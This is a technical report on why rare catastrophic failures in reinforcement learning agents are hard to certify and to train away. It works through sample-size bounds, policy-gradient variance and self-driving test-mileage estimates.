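# Learning highly reliable reinforcement learning agents: why guarantees against rare failures need more than ordinary sampling

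## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Researchers have used it to build programs that play video games, control simulated robots and drive simulated cars. They usually train such a program by running it many times and adjusting it to improve its average performance, and they usually test it by its average too. A good average is not enough for some uses, such as driving a car or flying an aircraft, where a program should almost never fail badly. That may mean less than once in millions of attempts. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that ordinary trial runs are a poor way to reach that level of reliability, because the failures that matter hardly ever occur in them.

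### Agents, episodes and returns

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture from a car's camera, and picks an action, such as braking. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's numerical parameters. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number for how good the step was, calculated with a formula the designers chose.

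Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, calls a task episodic if the interaction stops at some terminal state and then begins afresh from a new starting point. One such run is an episode. For a simulated car, an episode might start at a random spot on a random road and stop at the finish line or at a crash. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

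G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The starting point, the environment and sometimes the policy itself are random, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Its expected return is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. The standard aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

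In this report, a failure is an episode that ends in an outcome the designers have defined beforehand as catastrophic. A tester records a failure as 1 and any other episode as 0. The failure probability, p, is the chance that an episode ends in failure when episodes occur at their natural frequency, meaning as often as the environment would produce them without interference.

If x is the initial condition of an episode and f(x) is the chance that the agent fails when it starts from x, then p is the average of f(x) over all initial conditions. So p can be small because the agent has a slight chance of failing everywhere, or because it fails nearly always in a few situations that seldom arise. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the second pattern in agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people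 did on average, but failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. Random sampling almost never found those mazes.

### What the DeepMind researchers claimed

In an appendix to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) wrote that learning highly reliable agents will likely require "a significant departure" from some current practices, and the hedges "likely" and "some" are part of the claim. They reasoned that such agents fail too rarely for what they called vanilla Monte Carlo to provide the necessary guarantees. Vanilla Monte Carlo means drawing episodes at their natural frequency and averaging the outcomes, which they described as the standard method for evaluating agents in reinforcement learning. They also credited earlier work on rare events by Frank and colleagues (2008).

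The work was presented as a talk at a 2018 workshop on security in machine learning and as a poster at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, in 2019. Its experiments concern testing. Uesato and colleagues took agents for two standard tasks, controlling a simulated humanoid and driving a simulated car, and compared ways of finding their failures and estimating p. Their method took minutes to hours, while the standard one took days. They did not train a highly reliable agent with a new method and show that ordinary training falls short of it.

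So the claim about learning is an inference from results about testing. If a tester seldom sees a failure under ordinary sampling, it is natural to infer that a learning algorithm seldom sees one either. But the learning algorithm's position is somewhat different, because it also has data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often, and it may generalise from them. Whether that is enough is a separate empirical question. A few months later, Kohli and colleagues, including Uesato, called for developers to reconsider training algorithms as well as tests, but the training results they offered in support came from image classifiers, not from agents acting over many steps.

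The term "Monte Carlo" has a narrower sense in textbooks than it does here, which can mislead readers. In Murphy's account, a Monte Carlo method estimates the value of a state (the return expected from there on) by running the episode to its end and moving the estimate towards the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning, its usual counterpart, updates the estimate after every step, moving it towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state. Temporal-difference learning often makes much better use of data, but the criticism still applies to it, because both methods learn from whatever episodes happen to occur. If none of those episodes contains a certain kind of crash, neither method has any direct evidence about it.

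The same is partly true of prioritised experience replay, a refinement in which the algorithm stores past steps and replays the ones it predicted badly more often. This can help it learn more from a single recorded failure, but it cannot replay a failure that has not happened.

### Expected return, failure probability and worst case

People who discuss reliability often confuse three quantities, which an invented example can distinguish. Policy A earns 0.99 in every episode. Policy B earns 1 in every episode but loses 100 in one episode out of 10,000. Policy C is like B, except that it loses 100 only once in a million episodes. If each loss of 100 counts as a failure, the three quantities are as follows.

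| Policy | Expected return | Failure probability | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | −99 |
| C | 0.9999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −99 |

A and B have the same expected return, although A never fails and B does, and C has a higher expected return than either. B and C have the same worst case, although C fails a hundred times less often. The worst case is also a severe standard in any environment with enough randomness, because some unlucky sequence of events may lead every policy to disaster. Failure probability distinguishes all three policies but leaves out everything else of interest, so a car that never leaves the garage would do as well as possible, with a failure probability of zero.

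A larger penalty for failure would make the objective favor A, but it would not make B's failures more likely to appear in a test. With a penalty of 200, B's expected return drops to 0.98, which is below A's. If a tester runs B for 1,000 episodes, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. In about nine tests out of ten, then, B's measured average is exactly 1, which beats A. This is true whether the penalty is 100, 200 or a million, because the average includes no failures.

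Failure probability is an expected value, the average of those ones and zeros, so the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning can handle it. The example also shows that the difficulty lies in estimating it. A designer who discounts rewards and cares about late failures must also deal with a problem separate from sampling. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 100 at step 500 lowers the return, measured from the start of the episode, by only about 0.66.

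Informal writing mixes these terms freely. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a widely read post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the average-case performance that benchmarks measure with the "worst-case" performance that self-driving cars must match. It bases the contrast on about one traffic death per 100 million miles in the United States, or one fatal decision in 10 billion, assuming 100 decisions per mile. This is a failure rate rather than a worst case, which is a fatal crash for both human and machine drivers.

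A commenter on the post objected that drivers make few life-or-death decisions, since they can correct most bad decisions with the next one. The objection matters beyond driving because a failure probability depends heavily on what counts as one trial. The same accident record gives a probability of one in 100 million per mile or one in 10 billion per decision. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) addressed this problem in conventional software by matching the measure to the system's job. It used the rate of failures over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, the probability of failure on demand for an emergency shutdown system, and the probability of getting through a whole mission where a mission has a natural length. Failure probability per episode is closest to the mission measure.

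How small the failure probability should be depends on how many trials there will be. Civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours looks excessively strict for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini point out that under this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime.

### Certifying, selecting and training

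The claim about vanilla Monte Carlo runs together three tasks, and the evidence is not equally direct for all of them.

Certifying an agent means showing that its failure probability is below some target. A clean record over 1,000 episodes does little to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails on average once in 10,000 episodes, because the second agent would also have a clean record about nine times in ten. More episodes would help, but the number required rises as the target falls.

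Selecting means picking the most reliable of several candidates, for example when a developer has trained many versions and can release only one. In some respects this is less demanding than certification, because the tester needs only the order of the candidates, not their exact failure probabilities. But if no candidate fails during testing, the tester can't rank them by their failures. Choosing by average return instead can favor the less reliable agent, as it does in most 1,000-episode comparisons of A with B. Uesato and colleagues found that, for the agents they tested, vanilla Monte Carlo was sometimes inadequate even with as much computing power as the training had used, so a record without failures can be misleading.

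The part of the claim about training rests on inference, and it depends on the word "efficiently". With unlimited episodes, ordinary sampling would include every kind of failure in its right proportion, but no developer has unlimited episodes. If an algorithm updates policy B on batches of 1,000 episodes, roughly one batch in ten contains a failure. In the other nine, the data favour whatever B does to earn 1 instead of 0.99, including any risks it takes to do so.

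Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, later made a similar, more general argument. They argue that most driving data contain very little information about dangerous events, and that as a vehicle becomes safer, there are fewer such events to learn from, which makes further progress harder. Their argument covers deep learning for self-driving cars in general, including recognizing objects and predicting what pedestrians will do. It gives the training claim theoretical support that the 2018 experiments did not provide, but it relies on its own assumptions about how much can be learned from ordinary data.

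In practice, a developer can handle these three tasks separately. For example, they might train an agent entirely on ordinary episodes and then certify it with a cleverer form of testing. The methods that Uesato and colleagues tried would, if anything, make that easier.

### Being reliable and being shown to be reliable

An agent's reliability is a property of the agent and does not depend on whether anyone has evidence for it. If policy A never fails, it is perfectly reliable, even though a tester who has watched it for 1,000 episodes cannot be very confident of that.

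Littlewood and Strigini based their account of critical software on this difference. They separated three problems: specifying how dependable a system must be, building it to be that dependable, and validating it, which meant gaining confidence that it is. They were mainly concerned with validation. They reported a common fear that engineers were building systems whose requirements nobody could validate even if the systems met them. They thought the honest options in such a case were to put the system into service with limited confidence, keep it out of service, or set a less demanding requirement and openly defend that as a decision about acceptable risk.

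The 2018 claim blurs this distinction. It is about learning reliable agents, but the reason it gives is that sampling cannot supply guarantees. Strictly, that reason does not establish the conclusion, because ordinary training might produce a highly reliable agent that nobody can prove is reliable. The argument needs another premise. One candidate is that training must encounter failures in order to remove them, which is an empirical claim about learning algorithms. Another is that an agent nobody can vouch for does not count as a success where lives depend on it, which is a judgement about what developers owe to other people. The second premise seems right for aircraft and reactors. It also makes the claim less surprising, since the difficulty is then in showing that an agent is reliable rather than in training it.

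"Guarantee" also has more than one meaning. Kohli and colleagues write that no amount of testing can formally guarantee a system's behaviour, and by this they mean a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. Guarantees based on sampling are weaker. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stressed that nobody ever knows for certain that a system fails less often than a stated rate. They preferred to state such a claim together with the confidence in it. They added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubt had then shifted to other matters, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy.

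A guarantee here consists of an upper bound ε on the failure probability p, a confidence level 1−δ, and the assumptions on which both depend. For example, an agent might be guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to fail in fewer than one episode in a million, provided that the test episodes resemble those it will meet in use.

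## How many episodes a guarantee takes

The most direct way to get such a guarantee is to run the agent for many episodes and observe no failures. A short calculation gives the number of episodes needed.

### A clean record

Suppose that an agent's failure probability is ε or higher. Each episode then goes well with a probability of at most 1 − ε. If the episodes are independent, all n of them go well with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is slightly less than e^(−εn). For a guarantee at confidence 1 − δ, this probability must be no greater than δ. Solving for n gives

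n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε clean episodes. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The confidence level describes the test, not the agent. At 95% confidence, if many agents took the test and all had a failure probability of ε or more, at most about one in twenty would pass by luck. Raising the confidence to 99.9% multiplies the number of episodes by only 2.3, because that number depends logarithmically on the allowed chance of passing by luck. Lowering ε by a factor of ten, however, takes ten times as many episodes.

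The table below applies the formula at 95% confidence. Its last column converts the number of clean episodes into processor time, assuming 2.5 seconds per episode. That is roughly how long each episode took for the simulated humanoid in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, where 8 million episodes took 231 processor-days.

| Target ε | Episodes, none failing | Episodes, one failing | Processor time, none failing |
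|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 2 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 21 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 9 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 3 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 2.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 470 million | 24 years |

A thousand processors could run the episodes in the bottom row in about nine days, so even that target is feasible for a developer with a fast simulator. Running that many episodes becomes impractical when each one needs a real machine, a person to supervise it, or a slow and detailed simulator. Uesato and colleagues imagined a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to show a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per mile, and they wrote that reasonable confidence would take at least 100 million miles of test driving.

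By the formula, 100 million clean miles would give only 63% confidence, and 95% would take 300 million. The paper's appendix makes a slip in the opposite direction, putting the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p episodes at more than 50%. The limit given just before it, e^(−c) after c/p episodes, makes that chance e^(−2), or about 13.5%, and the chance is 50% after about 0.69/p episodes. The slip does not affect the argument, because the number of episodes needed still grows in proportion to 1/p.

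### When an episode fails

One failure does not rule out a guarantee, but the test then needs more episodes. It needs enough that an agent with failure probability ε would have at most a 5% chance of finishing with no more than one failure. That takes about 4.7/ε episodes, or 58% more than a test with no failures. With two failures, it takes about 6.3/ε.

The tester has to choose the rule before starting. Suppose a tester plans for 3/ε clean episodes, sees one failure, and then continues to a total of 4.7/ε episodes, passing the agent if it doesn't fail again. An agent with failure probability ε then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

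A test that allows no failures also often rejects agents that meet the target. The humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues studied most closely failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so it met a target of one in 100,000. But it had only about a 6.5% chance of getting through the necessary 300,000 episodes without a failure. An agent ten times more reliable than the target would pass about three times in four, and an agent would have to be nearly 60 times more reliable to pass 95% of the time. Allowing a few failures means that fewer good agents are rejected, but the test then needs more episodes.

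Developers also tend to fix the failures they find. If a developer retrains the agent after a failure, the old agent's clean episodes are no longer direct evidence about the new one. The count restarts at zero unless the developer assumes that retraining did no harm. For the same reason, training episodes don't count towards a guarantee for the finished agent. Training the humanoid took roughly 275,000 episodes, and certifying it to a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take slightly more than another 275,000.

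Choosing among candidate agents requires still more episodes. If 50 agents each have a failure probability of exactly ε, each has a 5% chance of completing 3/ε test episodes without a failure, and there is a 92% chance that at least one of them does. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the tester can divide δ by 50, which raises the requirement to 6.9/ε episodes per agent.

It is easy to read too much into a record without failures. In the humanoid experiments, Uesato and colleagues ranked 50 versions of the agent by running each one for 160,000 episodes. Two versions never failed, and the researchers assigned them a failure probability of 1 in 160,000 instead of zero, which they described as conservative. That is more cautious than zero, but 160,000 episodes without a failure support only an upper bound of about 1 in 53,000 at 95% confidence.

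### Average return and the size of the penalty

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning theory concern expected return. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees of this type, in which an algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing a policy whose expected return is within e of the best possible. The number of episodes needed typically grows as ln(1/δ)/e². For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the best possible rate is about SAH³/e², ignoring logarithmic factors.

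Guarantees of this kind protect a developer against an unlucky training run, but they still permit rare failures. Suppose each failure reduces the return by one unit. A policy within 0.01 of the best possible return could then have one more failure per 100 episodes than the best policy. Reducing that to one extra failure per million episodes requires setting e to 10⁻⁶, which makes 1/e² a trillion.

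Hoeffding's inequality shows where the square comes from. It applies to the average of independent quantities that all lie within a known range. If returns span a range of a, the true expected return is unlikely to fall short of the measured average by more than e, with confidence 1 − δ, once

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2e²)

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the developer can accept an error of 0.01, this comes to about 15,000 episodes. That is feasible, and the number does not depend on how rare failures are. But a penalty for failure widens the range of returns. In the invented example of policies A, B and C, returns ran from −99 to 1, so a is 100 and the same accuracy takes 150 million episodes. Uesato and colleagues applied this reasoning to their car company, assuming each trip is one mile long. A crash costs the company about 100 million times as much as a normal trip earns. They concluded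 that reaching a given accuracy would take 10¹⁶ times as many trips as it would if a crash cost no more than a normal trip earns.

That figure overstates the difficulty, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of episodes that is always enough but not always necessary. It depends only on the range of returns, even though nearly all returns fall in a small part of that range. A tester who treats failures separately needs far fewer episodes. In the invented example, 30,000 episodes without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. A failure lowers the return by at most 100, so failures can then lower the expected return by less than 0.01. The same episodes are more than enough to estimate the ordinary part of the return. This approach takes about 3a/e episodes without a failure, a number that grows in proportion to the penalty rather than its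 square. For the car company, the factor falls from 10¹⁶ to around 10⁸.

A factor of 100 million is still out of reach for test driving. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that the exact bound depends on the estimator and the inequality used, but argued that any approach relying only on "uninformed random sampling" would face similar problems.

### Estimating the failure probability

An upper bound is sometimes not enough, because an insurer may want to know the failure probability p itself, and a regulator may want to compare it with the rate for human operators. The failure rate measured over n episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as p does, but even a small absolute error can be too large to distinguish agents with very different failure rates. An estimate of zero is within 0.001 of the truth both for an agent that fails once in 2,000 episodes and for one that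 fails once in a billion.

Relative error is more useful here. Dividing the standard error by p gives approximately

1 / √(np)

The precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees, since np is the expected number of failures in the test. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100/p episodes. For an agent that fails once in a million episodes, that is 100 million episodes, or 33 times as many as a test with no failures needs to bound the failure rate at one in a million.

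Uesato and colleagues had a looser goal of estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three 95% of the time. On the humanoid, vanilla Monte Carlo needed 510,000 episodes. A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. Around this sample size, an estimate is close enough only if the test contains at least two failures. If the agent fails with probability p, the chance of seeing fewer than two drops to 5% after about 4.7/p episodes, which is about 520,000 for an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes. To get a reliable value to check their estimates against, the researchers ran 20 million humanoid episodes, and they still put its uncertainty at up to 20% (two standard errors).

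### Whether better analysis could help

These figures assume particular ways of analysing the data, but no other method can manage with substantially fewer episodes if the tester knows only their outcomes. An agent might never fail in one environment and fail with probability ε per episode in another. The second environment produces n clean episodes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and when it does, its data are identical to data from the first. A method that always certifies the agent in the first environment must then also certify it in the second. To keep the probability of that error below δ, the tester needs about ln(1/δ)/ε episodes, which is the clean-record formula again. For δ = 0.05, allowing the method to reject the agent in the first environment one time in ten lowers the requirement only from 3.0/ε to 2.9/ε.

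*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of argument to learning. The learner has an unusually easy task, because it can query a simulator for the result of any action in any state. At the start it chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state, where the learner receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The other usually leads there too, but with probability p it leads to a state where the learner receives nothing from then on. A second environment is identical except that the two actions swap roles.

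The learner draws N samples of each action. In both environments, the probability that none of them contains the rare transition is (1 − p)^N. When this happens, the learner has the same data in either environment, so it must choose in the same way, and any choice is wrong in one of the two. Its error probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to at least (1 − p)^N. If N is at most 1/(4p), the sum is at least 3/4, so in at least one environment the learner errs with probability at least 3/8. This holds for every learning algorithm, including randomized ones.

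The proof depends on Wang and colleagues' objective, which judges a policy by its worst case over a set of possible environments. In this part of the proof, the set is so wide that any possible transition can be treated as certain. The risky action is then worthless, and choosing it is a serious mistake. Under expected return, the same mistake would reduce the later reward by only a fraction p, and a learner could reasonably ignore it. So the result supports the 2018 claim for agents that must avoid rare failures, but does not show that ordinary reinforcement learning is inefficient at maximizing expected return.

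The number of samples needed also grows with the number of states S and actions A, because any action in any state might have its own rare transition. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) studies an agent that maximizes the lowest return it could receive. It proves that learning the best policy takes on the order of SA/p samples, where p is now the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment, and gives an algorithm that needs no more than that, apart from logarithmic factors. The accuracy e does not appear in this formula because the learner only has to find out which transitions are possible, not how likely they are.

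A learner without a simulator it can query at will also has to reach the dangerous state before it can sample anything there. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound for this case, again for an agent concerned with its lowest possible return. The bound depends on how likely the agent is to reach the state and how likely the rare transition is from there. They reasoned that the learner has to observe the transition at least once, since otherwise it has no basis for choosing between the actions.

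All of these proofs rely on pairs of environments that look identical until the rare event happens. Real environments often give more information. A car that will eventually hit a wall may first pass close to several others, and an engineer may know enough physics to predict which bends are dangerous. A tester who can choose the starting conditions might also start with the difficult ones and use importance sampling to correct the resulting estimate. The lower bound doesn't apply to a tester with such knowledge or control, but the guarantee then depends on the knowledge being correct.

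### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applies the clean-record formula to self-driving cars, with miles in place of episodes. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the report, the researchers used the binomial distribution to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

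A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. When the report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even with no deaths, that record would have shown only that the death rate was below about 210 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles would be needed.

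How far a fleet must drive depends on the severity of the outcome and how precise the estimate must be. In 2013, there were 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the rate of deaths. At those rates, measuring the injury rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would take about 125 million miles, and measuring the death rate as precisely would take almost 9 billion. Both distances are too low in practice because they treat every casualty as a separate event, when one crash can hurt several people.

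A driverless fleet as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 77 injuries in 100 million miles. Half that number would be good evidence that a fleet had a lower injury rate, provided that its roads and weather were comparable to those behind the human figure. The number of deaths over the same distance would reveal little about its death rate, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of killing no one. After a billion miles, five or fewer deaths would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the fleet was less deadly than human drivers. But its software would probably change many times over that distance, so the result would combine the records of different versions.

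Aviation engineers had met the same limit long before. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock's paper did not mention Littlewood and Strigini or Butler and Finelli, whom he described as its predecessors in aerospace. Another contributor, Phil Koopman, called the paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. Aviation requires even more testing. Its limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need more than 340 years.

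## Why rare failures barely shape training

A tester who sees no failures learns only that they are fairly rare. A training algorithm that sees none also updates the agent, and may make it worse, because the episodes it has seen include the rewards of taking a risk but none of the resulting failures.

### One update without a failure

Policy-gradient methods show the effect most simply. They estimate how the expected return would change with each of the policy's parameters, and then adjust the parameters to raise it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, work with the standard estimate, which for a single episode is

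ĝ = R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here R is the return, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ in state sₜ. ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The algorithm therefore makes every action in an episode more likely in proportion to the return, or less likely if the return was negative. It averages ĝ over a batch of episodes and takes a small step in that direction. The average of ĝ over all possible episodes is exactly the gradient of the expected return.

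A hypothetical agent makes one decision per episode. The safe action always returns 1. The risky action returns 1.01, but once in 100,000 episodes it leads to a crash that reduces the return by 10,000. Crashes therefore lose the agent an average of 0.1 per episode, which outweighs the 0.01 gain and leaves it 0.09 worse off than if it had chosen the safe action.

Suppose that the policy has a single parameter, which raises the chance of the risky action, and that it currently picks each action half the time. With the usual logistic formula, ∇ log π is ½ for the risky action and −½ for the safe one. If a batch contains 500 episodes of each kind and no crash, the average of ĝ is

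(500 × 1.01 × ½ − 500 × 1 × ½) / 1,000 = 0.0025

A batch without a crash gives a gradient estimate of 0.0025. This is positive, so the algorithm makes the risky action more likely. About one batch in 200 contains a crash, and its estimate is about −5. Averaging 199 estimates of 0.0025 and one of −5 gives the true gradient, −0.0225, but 199 of the 200 estimates have the wrong sign.

That average offers little protection if training stops before the first crash. After 10,000 risky episodes, there is about a 90% chance that the learner has seen no crash, in which case all of its evidence favours the risky action. Even when a crash occurs, common engineering practices can weaken its effect on training. Developers often cap the size of an update so that one unusual batch cannot ruin the network. With a cap of 0.1, the 199 small updates towards the risky action would add up to about 0.5, outweighing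 the crash's single update of at most 0.1. Normalising rewards, which is common in language-model training, can similarly shrink a large penalty.

### Raising the penalty

An obvious remedy is to make the penalty for a crash so large that it outweighs anything gained by reckless driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be for a car learning to overtake. An episode with an accident has return −r, and every other episode has a return between −1 and 1. Accidents with probability p lower the expected return by pr. A reckless policy might gain as much as 1 or 2 per episode by overtaking more often, so pr must exceed that gain to deter it. To keep the probability of an accident below p, the designer must therefore set r well above 1/p. For the p they had in mind, one in a billion, r must be above a billion.

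Their Lemma 3 shows what such a penalty does to the variance of the return. The variance is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first term. The average of R is at most pr + (1 − p) in size, so

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

When p is tiny and r is at least 1/p, the first term dominates and the variance is roughly pr². If r is 1/p, the variance is about 1/p, or a billion in their example, whereas the variance of the ordinary returns is at most 1. They concluded that under these conditions it is difficult to estimate even the expected return, "let alone its gradient".

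In the example of the risky action, the penalty can be smaller than 1/p because taking the risk gains only 0.01. Any penalty above 1,000 makes taking the risk worse on average than avoiding it. The table below gives the approximate number of risky episodes needed before the average loss is two standard errors from zero.

| Penalty for a crash | Average loss from the risk | Standard deviation of the return | Risky episodes needed |
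|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 6 | 1.6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 32 | 490,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 316 | 410,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.99 | 3,162 | 400,000 |

Raising the penalty helps at first, when the loss only slightly exceeds the gain. After that it raises the loss and the noise together, and the number of episodes levels off at 4/p. A learner needs about four or five crashes to be reasonably sure, and no penalty makes crashes happen more often. (With so few crashes, the two-standard-error rule is itself only approximate.)

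### Baselines and reused data

The standard way to reduce noise in the gradient is to subtract a baseline b from the return before multiplying. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action the agent chose. Subtracting it leaves the average of ĝ unchanged because the action probabilities sum to 1, so making one action more likely must make others less likely by the same total.

A baseline reduces the noise caused by uneven numbers of risky and safe episodes. Suppose a crash-free batch contains 520 risky episodes and 480 safe ones. Without a baseline, the average of ĝ is 0.0226, mostly because of the 40 extra risky episodes. With a baseline of 1.005, midway between the two returns, the average is 0.0025 again. But it still has the wrong sign, so in batches without a crash the baseline makes the algorithm strengthen the risky action more consistently.

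A baseline cannot do much about a crash, because the algorithm has to set the baseline without knowing which episodes will crash. A baseline of −10,000 would cancel the crash's return, but every other episode would then count as a return of about 10,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected that the high variance would move to the baseline, which the algorithm must also estimate from data. They took this as a reason to keep safety out of the learned part of the system and enforce it with hard constraints.

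Newer methods reduce variance by reusing episodes from earlier versions of the policy. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) proves that a family of such methods does about as well as any algorithm can in the worst case. It also proves that if rewards can be as large as R_max in either direction, then in some environments any algorithm that guarantees an expected return within e of the best needs a number of episodes proportional to R_max²/e². Reusing data therefore cannot, in general, avoid the need for more episodes when rewards span a wide range. But this limit applies to the hardest environments with rewards of that size, where large rewards need not be rare. For the risky action, with R_max at 10,000 and e at 0.01, it would suggest around a trillion episodes, although half a million are enough.

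### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng found a second source of noise, which does not depend on a large penalty. They divided the training data into critical events, which occur with a small probability P(B), and ordinary data. They then compared a gradient estimate that averages over all the data with one that sets the contribution of ordinary data to zero.

Their theorem assumes that ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so both estimates have the correct mean. It also assumes that the size of the gradient does not depend on whether an event is critical. Ordinary data then add only noise, and the first estimate has at least 1/P(B) times the variance of the second. For events that occur once in a million samples, the variance is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, where an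 increase of one means the event is ten times rarer.

In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng pointed out that the gradient itself is also very small in these conditions. As a rough calculation, if critical events contribute a gradient of ordinary size but occur with probability P(B), the overall gradient is proportional to P(B), while the noise stays the same. The number of samples needed therefore grows as 1/P(B)², which is a trillion samples for events with a probability of one in a million. A large enough penalty reduces the requirement to about 1/P(B), as in the table above, but no further.

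The risky action departs slightly from the first assumption. Its crash-free episodes should contribute nothing to the gradient, but they contribute 0.0025, a weak push in the wrong direction compared with −0.025 from the crashes. Liu and Feng allow for small departures of this kind. The second assumption fails badly, because a crash produces a gradient about 10,000 times larger than an ordinary episode does. Nearly all of the variance comes from the crashes, and discarding the ordinary episodes would reduce it by less than 1%. The theorem is a better guide when the penalty is moderate, or for a task like the one they had worked on, training simulated vehicles to provoke crashes with a car under test, because the vehicles learn almost nothing from ordinary driving.

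The invented agent also illustrates Liu and Feng's point that safer agents have less to learn from. By the time it takes the risky action in only one episode in 100, it crashes once in 10 million episodes. At that rate, the learner gets almost no further evidence about whether to avoid the action completely.

### Evidence from trained agents

These calculations suggest that an agent's reliability might fluctuate during training while its average return improves. Uesato and colleagues found something like this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, where they ran 50 versions of their humanoid agent for 160,000 episodes each. The versions came from evenly spaced points in training, excluding the beginning, when the agent fell often. Reliability did not rise steadily from one version to the next, whereas average return in deep reinforcement learning usually rises more or less steadily. The researchers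 attributed this difference to the rarity of failures during training, and warned that simply choosing the final version would not give a robust agent.

Some of the variation must be chance. A version that fails once in 110,000 episodes has about a 23% chance of no failures in 160,000 episodes and about an 18% chance of three or more, so two equally reliable versions could look very different. The researchers acknowledged that their measurements were noisy, though noise of this size matters much less for versions that failed often. The result comes from one kind of agent on one task, and nobody varied the frequency of failures to test whether it caused the variation. Neural networks in reinforcement learning can fluctuate for other reasons.

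Earlier experiments with simple video games show one such reason more directly. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent that began training under a human overseer, who blocked every catastrophic action. The overseer then stopped blocking, and the agent received a penalty for each catastrophe instead. It learned to avoid most of them, but its catastrophe rate seemed to settle at a low level above zero. In longer runs of Pong with the blocking left on, an agent still attempted a catastrophic action in about one episode in 100. Setting the learning rate to zero, so that the network stopped changing, reduced these attempts, but making the agent always choose its most probable action did not.

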